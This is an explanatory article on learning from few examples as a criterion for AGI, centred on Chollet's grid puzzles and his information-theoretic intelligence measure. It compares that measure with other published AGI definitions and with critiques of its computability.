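# Human-level learning from few examples as a criterion for general AI

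## What does learning from few examples have to do with general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Researchers and companies disagree about what would show that a system has it. Many judge a system by what it can do, such as how much paid work it could take over, while others judge it by how it learns. The latter consider a machine generally intelligent if it can master unfamiliar tasks from about as little data as a person needs, and they don't think a large stock of knowledge or skills is enough to show this. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gave this idea its best-known form in 2019, along with a set of grid puzzles for testing it. ARC Prize, the foundation that now maintains his tests, defines AGI in *ARC-AGI Series* as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

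### A grid puzzle

For example, in a made-up puzzle in the style of Chollet's, the solver gets three pairs of grids. Each pair has a "before" grid and an "after" grid, with coloured cells on a black background.

In the first pair, the "before" grid has a red L of four cells near the middle, a green bar of two cells to one side, and a single blue cell in an upper corner. In the "after" grid, the red L is on the bottom row, directly below its old position, and the green bar and blue cell have not moved. In the second pair, a yellow cross of five cells drops to the bottom row, while two red cells higher up stay where they were. In the third pair, a blue rectangle of six cells starts a few rows above a green bar of three cells. The rectangle drops and stops on top of the bar.

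The fourth grid has no partner. It is wider than the others and has a purple zigzag of seven cells, an orange square of four cells directly below it, and two grey cells near the top edge. The solver has to draw the "after" grid. A person will probably move the zigzag straight down until it touches the orange square and leave everything else alone, because the biggest shape falls until something stops it.

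The solver isn't told that rule and has to infer it from three examples. The examples also rule out some tempting alternatives. "Red shapes fall" fits the first pair but not the second, and "the highest shape falls" fits neither. Sample efficiency refers to how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and three examples is very little. The rule is also abstract, meaning that it doesn't depend on any particular colour or outline, so it covers a purple zigzag even though the examples contained nothing purple and no zigzags.

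### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Someone who spends a month solving only puzzles in which the biggest shape falls will become fast and nearly faultless, which demonstrates skill at that kind of puzzle. A newcomer who solves one at first sight demonstrates an ability to acquire skill, and would presumably also cope with a different kind of puzzle, such as one in which shapes swap colours or holes fill up.

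A machine can be highly skilled at one task without being able to learn others. A programmer who has worked out the rule for a puzzle can write a short program that finds the connected shapes, counts their cells and moves the largest one down until it hits something. The program will solve every puzzle of this type but is useless for any other. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) compares such a program to the ink and paper of a written proof, and attributes the intelligence to the person who found the solution. He gives the example of ANALOGY, a program Thomas Evans wrote in the 1960s to solve geometric analogies of the kind found in IQ tests. Chollet credits Evans, rather than the program, with solving them.

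Developers can also use training data to reach high skill at a task. Once the rule is known, a computer can generate ten million falling-shape puzzles with their answers, and a neural network can train on them until it rarely makes a mistake. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one in storage and returns the stored response. The table can barely generalise, and more data does not improve that ability. Even so, given a dense enough sample of situations, it could "solve" any task for which someone can generate unlimited examples, including any video game. Chollet says developers can "buy" skill with either unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

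His example from the research of the time is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

In 1973 the computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell listed what chess demands of human players, including planning, search, memory and several kinds of learning, and people expected that a program would need all of these to become a chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 using tree search, and by Chollet's account its builders learned little or nothing about human thought. He traces the mistaken expectation to an inference that works only for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a human master must have learned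 it using a general ability that could have been applied to law or carpentry instead, but a chess program doesn't acquire its skill that way.

The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever someone got a computer to do something clever, critics replied that it was not thinking. Chollet answers that the critics were right, and that those who accuse them of moving the goalposts confuse the process of intelligence, which took place in the programmers, with the program it produced. His answer doesn't let sceptics dismiss every future feat, because he names a task that would count, one that itself consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks. A good score on puzzles that are all different, and all new to the solver, comes much closer to this than a good score on chess.

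He also grants that skill is the right thing to measure when doing the task is the only goal. Someone who only wants a chess machine has no reason to care how it came to play well. The objection applies when a system has to deal with situations its makers did not plan for.

Psychologists have had a similar distinction for decades. Raymond Cattell's theory of 1971 separates fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about what is unfamiliar, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill that a person has built up. The newcomer uses fluid intelligence to solve the falling-shape puzzle, but after a month of practice relies largely on crystallised intelligence. Chollet finds the same split in how AI researchers have defined their field. In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined it in terms of machines doing tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Deep Blue meets that definition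 but not one that goes back to John McCarthy, which concerns tasks that machines "have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

### What the solver brings along

Infinitely many rules fit the three pairs, including the rule that the biggest shape falls unless it is purple. People do not consider that rule, though it fits the examples just as well. To choose among the rules that fit, a learner has to assume something about which rules are likely. Chollet connects this with the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result that any two optimisation algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems. To do better than chance on the problems that actually come up, a learner needs assumptions that suit them.

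The knowledge and built-in features a system has when it starts a new task are usually called priors. Chollet divides human priors into bodily reflexes, assumptions about how to learn, and knowledge about the world. He wants intelligence tests to control only for knowledge about the world, because he considers the reflexes irrelevant and the assumptions about how to learn to be the intelligence that the tests should measure.

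Chollet bases his account of what people know from the start on psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge. It lists four basic systems: objects and how they behave, agents with goals, small numbers, and simple geometry. People use most of these to solve the falling-shape puzzle. They see the four red cells as one object, take the L at the bottom to be the same L as before, expect it to stop at an obstacle, compare sizes by counting, and recognise "directly below". Goals hardly matter in this puzzle, although Chollet notes that people can read many of his puzzles as showing the start and end of a deliberate action.

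The example also shows how hard it is to keep other knowledge out. Anyone who thinks of the shape as *falling* is drawing on experience of gravity, which is not among the principles Chollet lists. The puzzle can be solved without that experience, since the pairs show the direction of movement, but it surely helps. Chollet admits that developmental psychology has not yet established with much certainty what is innate, and claims only that core knowledge is a credible basis for a test. He excludes anything plainly acquired, such as words, arrows, or pictures of cats and dogs. ARC Prize uses English to explain why: a test in English would handicap a machine that had not trained on large amounts of text, just as it would handicap a person who did not speak the language.

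Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, the rate at which a learner turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. He wants the definition to be useful for building and testing systems, and says that other definitions may be valid in other contexts.

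Everyday comparisons between people and machines tend to leave out prior knowledge. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) records a November 2026 exchange in which Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, pointed out that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while developers of self-driving cars have billions of hours of data and still no car that drives itself everywhere. A reader replied, "Technically the 17 year old had 17 years of training." Both have a point, because the 20 hours measure the driving practice but leave out what the teenager had already learned about roads, objects and other people's intentions.

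### Degrees of generalisation

Solving a new puzzle can mean very different things, depending on how new the puzzle is. Chollet ranks degrees of generalisation on a scale. The lowest level is no generalisation at all, as with a program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every position, so that no position is new to it.

Local generalisation is the ability to handle new cases of a known type after plenty of examples of that type. The network trained on ten million falling-shape puzzles shows this ability when it solves another one. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers could not foresee, without further human help. Chollet's example is a household robot that can walk into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee. A comparable puzzle solver would cope with whatever new grid puzzle someone invents. Extreme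 generalisation covers tasks from a wide range of fields that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples outside biology. He uses "general intelligence" to mean extreme generalisation restricted to the kinds of task that fit within human experience. His stated goal for his own puzzles is to measure a form of generalisation that is "broad".

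The restriction to human experience matters because people are less general than they may feel. They are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb a computer could follow. Chollet compares human thought with human bodies, which can climb Everest and swim the Channel although they evolved for neither, but could not function on the surface of Venus. "General" in AGI can then only mean general in the way that people are, so people have to be the standard of comparison.

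A scale of novelty also has to specify who a task is new to. In ordinary machine learning, the task has to be new to the system, so engineers hold back part of their data and test the system on it. By this standard the programmer's falling-shape program generalises very well, since it has never encountered the purple zigzag. But its author knew the rule. Chollet therefore asks for developer-aware generalisation, which is success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have encountered before. People also meet this standard, with evolution as the developer, because they handle situations that none of their ancestors faced. Test-makers therefore need to keep the tasks that count secret from developers, because otherwise the score may reflect the developers' own cleverness.

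Chollet judged in 2019 that the deep-learning systems of the day were stuck at local generalisation. He thought their descendants might get further, but that showing it would require measuring generalisation rather than skill. By September 2026, ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions that descends from his puzzles, offered such a measurement. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels when it ran with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said of the model, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Part of the disagreement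 may be about what "AGI" means. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that Brockman had not tied his statement to any particular definition, test or threshold.

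## Which definitions of general AI require learning from little data?

Before Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived, others had made the same claim. Semafor reported in spring 2026 that Nvidia's chief executive and the physicist who coined the term had both recently done so. The best AI models then scored below 1% on the games in ARC-AGI-3, though models have since become far better at them. Those low scores contradicted either claim only if the person making it defined AGI in terms of learning, and many definitions of AGI are not framed that way.

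### ARC Prize's definition

ARC Prize also gives a fuller definition, which says an AGI would be able "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This requires both breadth and efficiency, and a system could have one without the other. A machine that could eventually learn everything people can, but only with a thousand times as much practice, would not be efficient enough. One that learned any grid puzzle from three examples but could learn nothing else would be too narrow.

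ARC Prize's definition of AGI does not require a system to have any particular skill already. A machine that knew no law could meet it if it could learn law from about as many books and cases as a student reads. ARC Prize rejects the popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, because it does not count skill gained from large amounts of training data as intelligence. It still grants that such automation is a useful goal.

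Efficiency also has to be measured against a particular resource, because a learner may use little of one and a lot of another, whether examples, practice, time, electricity or money. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, ARC Prize counts a player's actions to measure how much experience of the game the player needed, and reports the cost of computing separately. GPT-6 Astra did better than the median person on nearly every level in a run that cost $17,332.

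Nothing in the definition restricts it to abstract tasks, since cookery and driving are skills too. The abstract tasks come from ARC Prize's tests.

Breadth is much harder to test than efficiency. No test covers every skill that people can learn, so any test has to use a sample, and ARC-AGI-3 uses a small one. ARC Prize describes the benchmark as having a "tightly bounded scope and format", with deterministic game mechanics and closed-ended goals, so it doesn't test the unpredictable, open-ended learning involved in a violin lesson or a first week in a new job.

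### Quick learning as one requirement among several

Some definitions include learning from little data in a longer list of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It bases its list on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that incorporates Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory over decades using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory.

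Hendrycks and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI score", and reserve the name AGI for a system that scores 100%. Learning from few examples falls mainly under two of the ten. One is on-the-spot reasoning, the ability to solve new problems that habit and stored knowledge cannot solve alone, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) equates with fluid reasoning. The other is long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what recent experience has taught. The scores for two OpenAI models were as follows:

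| What the test covers | Weight | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: deduction | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Reasoning: induction | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Reasoning: other people's mental states | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Reasoning: planning | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Reasoning: adaptation | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory storage | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| All ten abilities | 100% | 27% | 57% |

Induction means finding the rule behind what one observes, as in the falling-shape puzzle. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC-AGI challenge under on-the-spot reasoning. Their example for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, and is told only whether each choice was right. The storage tests include recalling the name of someone met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. People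 can often do these things after a single exposure.

The definition therefore limits data only through the format of its tests. A system that needed thousands of cards to find the sorting rule would fail the card test. But Hendrycks and colleagues set no limit on what a model may have learned before the test. They warn that companies sometimes train on material very similar to a test, and advise evaluators to reword questions or use different ones.

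Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how a model can appear to learn without retaining anything. Developers can include an entire codebase or a long history of instructions in the text that the model processes with each request. The model can use this material only while it remains in that text. They call this a "capability contortion", in which working memory makes up for missing long-term storage, and argue that it becomes too expensive and unwieldy for tasks that take days or weeks. Under their scoring, a model could therefore get credit for induction by solving a puzzle from three examples, but none for storage if it forgot the puzzle afterwards.

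Induction and adaptation together make up only 5% of the score. Since AGI requires 100%, even the single point for adaptation can keep a system from qualifying, but a reader who sees only a total of 95% may miss the weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a system that scores 90% but has no long-term storage and so would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further and changes how the scores are combined, on the grounds that general intelligence means being adequate in every domain. GPT-5's zero for storage lowers its total by ten points in a plain sum, but would reduce the total to zero in a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores.

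*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, finds that Hendrycks and colleagues also do not specify whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in March, has a similar list, with learning as one of ten faculties, separate from reasoning and memory. Learning includes forming concepts, improving through practice, learning from rewards, copying others and picking up a language. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to machines and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Both groups would get the same instructions and the same worked examples, if any, so a machine could not be given more examples than people. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they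 restrict data during the test but not before it, although they want the test items kept private.

Burnell and colleagues do not name a score at which a system becomes AGI. In their view, a system below the human median in any faculty has a significant weakness, and one above it in all ten can match at least half of the sample in each. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. They do say that a system that lags behind people in one or more faculties cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Nobody can yet apply this rule to learning with confidence, because learning is, by their account, among the areas that lack good benchmarks.

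The forecasting site Metaculus has a definition with explicit numerical limits. Its question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* dates from January 2020, and now asks about the first "weakly general AI" system instead. In the older version, a single system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a former contest for chatbots
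- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense determines what a word such as "it" refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

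The last two criteria limit data, but neither limit is very strict. Developers may train the system on any mathematics problems arguably distinct from SAT exams. They may also give it 100 hours with the video game, fifty times the two hours of practice that professional testers had before supplying human scores for 49 Atari games, according to AI Impacts' *Atari early*. A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), sets the limit at 30 minutes.

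The SAT cap could exclude a language model trained on much of the public web, however well it does mathematics, because its training data probably includes more than ten SAT exams. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote.

### Definitions with no limit on data

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires high performance but sets no condition on how a system achieves it, so a system trained on millions of examples for every occupation could qualify.

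Other definitions in this family differ mainly in the threshold they set. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of what forecasters mean by the term, includes "high-level machine intelligence", which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. It also covers definitions based on AI's measurable impact on the whole economy.

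Supporters of economic definitions usually argue that they can be checked against something people care about. The usual objection is that economic value doesn't always indicate general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent, and cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. The iPhone example is a stronger objection to that profit threshold than to the charter's definition, because an iPhone does not do most human jobs.

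*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper usually known as "Levels of AGI", comes closer to requiring quick learning. It reviews nine definitions and rates systems by performance and generality. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues consider this ability a key prerequisite for generality, but they do not limit how many examples or how much practice a system may use. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals one level lower, as "Emerging AGI".

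One of the nine definitions comes from Murray Shanahan's 2015 book *The Technological Singularity*, which describes AGI as unspecialised AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". Like ARC Prize's definition, it requires breadth, but it doesn't require efficient learning. Learning from few examples can support the claim that AGI already exists as well as the claim that it doesn't. In another of the nine entries, from 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the day were already AGI, partly because they could "learn" a task from a few examples in a prompt. Morris and colleagues replied that a system also has to do its many tasks reliably.

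Two of their principles help explain why they set no limit on data. The first is to define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of the process behind it. Someone who agrees with Chollet could accept this and reply that learning a task from three examples is itself a capability. The second is to test systems on real-world tasks that people value, which makes coloured grids and unfamiliar games a less natural choice.

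The most general definition takes no account of people at all. Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, defined intelligence as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They developed the idea further in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their measure adds up an agent's performance over all environments that a computer could simulate:

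Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. A 10-bit program gives an environment a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gives it a weight of about one in a million.

The formula contains no term for data, but slow learning usually lowers the score, because an agent's V is lower when it misses reward while still learning how an environment works. If two agents end up equally good at a game, the one that learned faster will normally have collected more reward. The difference is small in environments where the reward comes late. The measure also deducts nothing for prior knowledge. An agent whose makers had built in good strategies for the simplest environments would get full credit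 for them, although Chollet would attribute that skill to the built-in knowledge rather than to the agent's intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's measure is a scale with no threshold for general intelligence. Nobody can compute it exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case.

### The definitions compared

| Definition | Does it limit data? | Does it require abstract tasks? | What would count as meeting it |
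|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Yes, to about what a person needs | No, though its tests consist of them | Learning any skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Only during the test | Yes, for a small part of the score | 100% across ten abilities of a well-educated adult |
| Burnell and colleagues | Only during the test | In part, under concept formation and reasoning | No set threshold, but falling behind people in any of ten faculties rules a system out |
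| Metaculus | Yes, for one game and one exam | No | One system that meets all four criteria |
| OpenAI | No | No | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | No, though the system must learn new skills | No | Matching the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks |
| Legg and Hutter | No, though slow learning usually lowers the score | No, though the environments include them | No threshold, only higher and lower scores |

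A hypothetical machine does most office work better than the people who do it now. It can answer customers, check contracts, keep accounts and plan projects because its makers collected huge numbers of examples of each task. When a firm introduces a new kind of expense claim, the machine needs several thousand completed claims before it gets them right, while a new clerk needs three and a short explanation.

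This machine is not AGI by ARC Prize's definition, however much office work it does. It also narrowly fails the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. Even with full marks elsewhere, it could lose the 5% for induction and adaptation and some of the 4% for associative memory, which includes remembering a procedure, leaving it with a score above 90%. Burnell and colleagues would presumably find it below the human median in learning, and so unable to match the generality of human intelligence.

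The same machine could well qualify as "Competent AGI" under Morris and colleagues' scheme if it is as good at other non-physical tasks as it is at office work. It can learn new skills, though slowly, and the rating requires median performance on most tasks, not all. An assessor might refuse the rating if they treated learning new skills as a strict prerequisite and compared the machine's learning speed with a person's.

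Metaculus limits how long a machine can play *Montezuma's Revenge* while learning it, so the result could depend on both the number of attempts and how long each one lasts. At three minutes each, 1,500 attempts would take 75 hours, which is within the limit, but 3,000 would take 150 hours and exceed it. The machine would also have to meet Metaculus's other three criteria.

OpenAI's definition is the most favourable to the machine, but office work is only part of the economy, so the machine would also need to do well in enough other occupations to cover most economically valuable work. It would also have to be "highly autonomous", which is doubtful if people have to prepare thousands of examples whenever a task changes. The need for new examples would hardly matter in an office where procedures stay the same for years, but if they changed every week, the machine would always lack data on the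 current ones, and the clerk who needs three examples would be worth more to the firm.

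## How can learning efficiency be put into a formula?

The clerk needs three expense claims to learn from and the machine needs several thousand, but these counts alone don't measure how efficiently each learns. The clerk may have filled in similar forms for years, many of the machine's claims may repeat one another, and next month's claims may look nothing like this month's. The formal part of Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* accounts for prior knowledge, experience and novelty by expressing all three as shares of the information in a solution to the task.

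### Information as program length

Chollet takes this unit from algorithmic information theory. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each worked out the theory's central idea in the 1960s. The algorithmic complexity H(s) of a string s of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs s on a fixed general-purpose computer. Legg and Hutter, who call the same quantity K, give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has low complexity because a very short program can print it. For a string recording a trillion coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself.

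A program is also a string of 0s and 1s, so it has a complexity too. Relative complexity, H(a|b), is the length of the shortest program that outputs a when given b as input, not counting the length of b. Suppose a is a program that drops the biggest shape in a grid and b is one that drops the smallest. H(a|b) is then small, because b needs only one change to become a. If b prints bus tickets instead, it hardly helps, and H(a|b) is about as large as H(a).

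### A grid puzzle in Chollet's terms

In this formalism, a task presents situations, scores the responses and returns feedback. In the falling-shape puzzle, each "before" grid is a situation, and the "after" grid the solver draws is a response, scored as right or wrong.

An intelligent system is whatever learns the task. It produces a skill program that responds to situations, and it updates itself after each piece of feedback. The short program that finds the largest shape and moves it down is a skill program. The intelligent system is the programmer who wrote it, or software that can write such programs from examples. For neural networks, Chollet counts the training algorithm as the intelligent system and the trained network as a skill program.

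The curriculum consists of the situations, responses and feedback that pass between the task and the system during training. Here it is the three worked pairs. In the evaluation phase that follows, the final skill program faces new situations without the system that produced it. Chollet explains that this phase only measures how skilled a system is at a given moment. A real exam, during which people go on thinking, would belong to the curriculum as a series of situations without feedback.

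A program's skill is its average score over all possible evaluations. The program counts as having solved the task if its skill reaches a threshold, θ, which the measurer sets. In the formulas below, Sol is the shortest program that reaches θ.

### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Priors, P, are the share of the solution that the system already has at the start:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol|IS₀)] / H(Sol)

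IS₀ is the system before training. If Sol is 1,000 bits long and a 900-bit program could produce it with the help of IS₀, then IS₀ supplies 100 bits and P is 0.1. Only knowledge relevant to the task counts toward P. Storing the whole of case law would barely change a system's P for the falling-shape puzzle, but a built-in routine for finding connected shapes would raise it.

Experience, E, is the share that training makes available, added up over every step:

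E = Σ [H(Sol|ISₜ) − H(Sol|ISₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol)

ISₜ is the system at step t, and dataₜ is the data it receives at that step. The difference in brackets is how much closer the system could get to the solution by using that data perfectly. A pair of grids adds nothing to E if it contains no useful information or repeats a pair from which the system has already learned everything it can.

Slow learners have a higher E, the measure of experience, because repeated information is still new to them. Chollet compares a fast learner that absorbs all it needs in the first ten steps of a curriculum with a slow one that needs 90 more. He counts ten steps of experience for the fast learner and 100 for the slow one, even if both went through all 100.

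The third quantity, developer-aware generalisation difficulty or GD, measures how far the solution goes beyond the training examples:

GD = H(Sol|TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

TrainSol is the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples. It may lack something that new cases require. In the falling-shape puzzle, the rule "any shape with more than three cells falls" solves all three worked pairs, and it probably takes less code than a search for the largest shape. But if the orange square in the fourth grid is above the bottom row, this program will wrongly drop it too, because it has four cells. GD measures how much the program would have to change to work on new grids. If it already worked on them, GD would be zero.

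In Chollet's example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true, but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A program that stored the earlier points and copied the label of the nearest one would have got this right, but it is longer. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future makes a program longer, and that the shortest program that fits past data is often unprepared for new cases.

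The same gap between fitting examples and solving a task arose in a 2025 Google programming contest, where contestants wrote the shortest programs they could for 400 of Chollet's public puzzles. The organisers expected many to store the few known answers in compressed form rather than write a program that worked out the rule. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) describes the software that generated 100,000 further examples, hundreds for each puzzle. A program was eligible only if it got every example of its puzzle right.

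GD takes account of IS₀ because developers could otherwise write most of a solution into a system and still get credit for a difficult task. In Chollet's formula, GD is the fraction of the solution that the training solution and the initial system leave unexplained. He uses GD in that sense, though he mistakenly describes it as the fraction they "explain".

### The whole measure

Chollet combines these quantities as follows:

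Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

In the formula, ω is the value the measurer places on solving a task, and θ is the required skill. The sum covers only the curricula that lead the system to a solution, each weighted by its probability, p(C). A learner that reaches a solution only half the time therefore gets roughly half the credit. Chollet also gives a version in which the highest skill the system can reach replaces the fixed threshold θ.

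The last factor divides the generalisation difficulty (GD) by the total information that the system had about the task. A system that starts near the answer scores lower because its prior knowledge (P) adds to that total and also reduces GD. If the system already contains the whole solution, GD is zero, and so is its score for that task.

In an example with invented figures, the shortest solution to a grid puzzle takes 1,000 bits. System A starts with little relevant knowledge, while System B's developers have prepared it on similar puzzles. Both systems solve the puzzle every time, and ω and θ are 1.

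| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors (P) | 0.1 (100 bits) | 0.8 (800 bits) |
| Experience (E) | 0.3 (300 bits) | 0.1 (100 bits) |
| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | 0.4 (400 bits) | 0.05 (50 bits) |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.4 / 0.4 = 1.0 | 0.05 / 0.9 ≈ 0.06 |

System A scores 18 times as high as System B, although a test that counted correct answers would rank them equal. People disagree about whether practice on similar tasks counts as priors or as experience, but the formula has both in the denominator.

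The figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because real values are more constrained. GD cannot exceed 1 − P, since a training solution can only reduce the work that remains. When the worked examples show the right answers, GD should also be at least about 1 − P − E, because almost everything in the training solution was already in the examples. Both invented values of GD are therefore too low. System A's should be between 0.6 and 0.9, for a ratio of 1.5 to 2.25. System B's should be between 0.1 and 0.2, for a ratio of 0.11 to 0.22, so System A is still far ahead.

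### Why nobody can calculate the score

Nobody can compute H exactly, for the same reason nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's measure. If someone writes a working 800-bit program for a puzzle, H(Sol) is at most 800, but a shorter program might still exist. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) cites Chaitin's theorem that no formal system can prove that a string's complexity exceeds a certain limit.

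Approximating H doesn't solve the problem. Gurevich (2024) proves in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of H. If one did, subtracting that distance would give a computable lower bound on H that grew without limit, and a known theorem rules out any such bound.

The result also depends on the reference machine, which is the computer or programming language used to measure length. Chollet notes that switching machines changes H by no more than a constant, since one machine can run a program that imitates the other. Gurevich objects that a constant can change a ratio hugely. In his example, GD is 1/100 in one language, and another language adds a million bits to every length, which raises GD to 1,000,001/1,000,100, or nearly 1. The same task then goes from requiring almost no generalisation to requiring almost as much as possible.

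A language like that would be perverse, and Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for reasonable machines. But even a small constant matters when solutions are short, as they are for most grid puzzles. Adding 1,000 bits to every length in the invented example would raise System A's ratio from 1.0 to 3.5 and System B's from 0.06 to about 1.2. System A would then score three times as high as System B, instead of 18 times. If the solution were a million bits long and the shares stayed the same, the extra 1,000 bits would hardly change the ratios.

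One obvious remedy is to fix a single language with as little built-in information as possible, which Gurevich accepts one could do. In such a language, every solution to a grid puzzle would first have to define what a shape is. The other is to add relevant knowledge. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) discusses the same problem for prediction, and suggests putting prior knowledge in front of a short string so that the choice of machine matters less. For grid puzzles, one might measure lengths in a language with ready-made commands for core knowledge. But the choice of commands would affect which puzzles counted as difficult. A command for "move until contact" would make the falling-shape puzzle almost trivial, but would not shorten the solution to a puzzle about symmetry.

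### What the measurer chooses

The measurer also decides which tasks to include and how much value to give each. Suppose one learner has a ratio of 2.0 on grid puzzles and 0.2 on legal tasks, while another has 0.5 and 1.0. If both kinds of task have a value of 1, the first learner scores higher, 1.1 to 0.75. If legal tasks have a value of 3, the second scores higher, 1.75 to 1.3. Chollet acknowledges this and calls the values a "subjective frame of reference". Someone who wants to measure human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks that are irrelevant to human experience. A better curriculum also raises the same learner's score.

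*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that Chollet's approach may define intelligence so tightly around one class of abstract puzzle that a benchmark measures only aptitude for those puzzles. This objection applies more to his puzzles than to his formula, which works for any set of tasks. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) calls both his measure and Legg and Hutter's "highly subjective" because they treat intelligence as a property of software, although what software does depends on the interpreter that connects it to the world.

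Legg and Hutter leave much less to the measurer, because their formula specifies which environments count and how much. Both formulas give Deep Blue a low score, Legg and Hutter's because it can only play chess and Chollet's because its builders supplied its skill. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits, whereas in Chollet's formula a task earns credit only if the simplest program that fits the examples is not good enough. Legg and Hutter's measure also depends on the reference machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score comes almost entirely from environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, and the machine determines which environments those are. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that with a suitable machine, any strategy a computer can carry out, even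 doing nothing, can come as close as one likes to the top score. They do this by giving a very large weight to an environment in which any agent that departs from the chosen strategy never receives another reward.

### Computation and energy

Chollet's formula counts only information. He notes that it leaves out time, energy, the risks of gaining experience, and the computation needed to produce and run a skill program. In 2019, he thought information efficiency was the most useful focus for AI research, and said it often serves as a proxy for energy and risk. Computation is still a large omission, because a system could search through all of the more than 10³⁰¹ possible programs of up to 1,000 bits without lowering its score.

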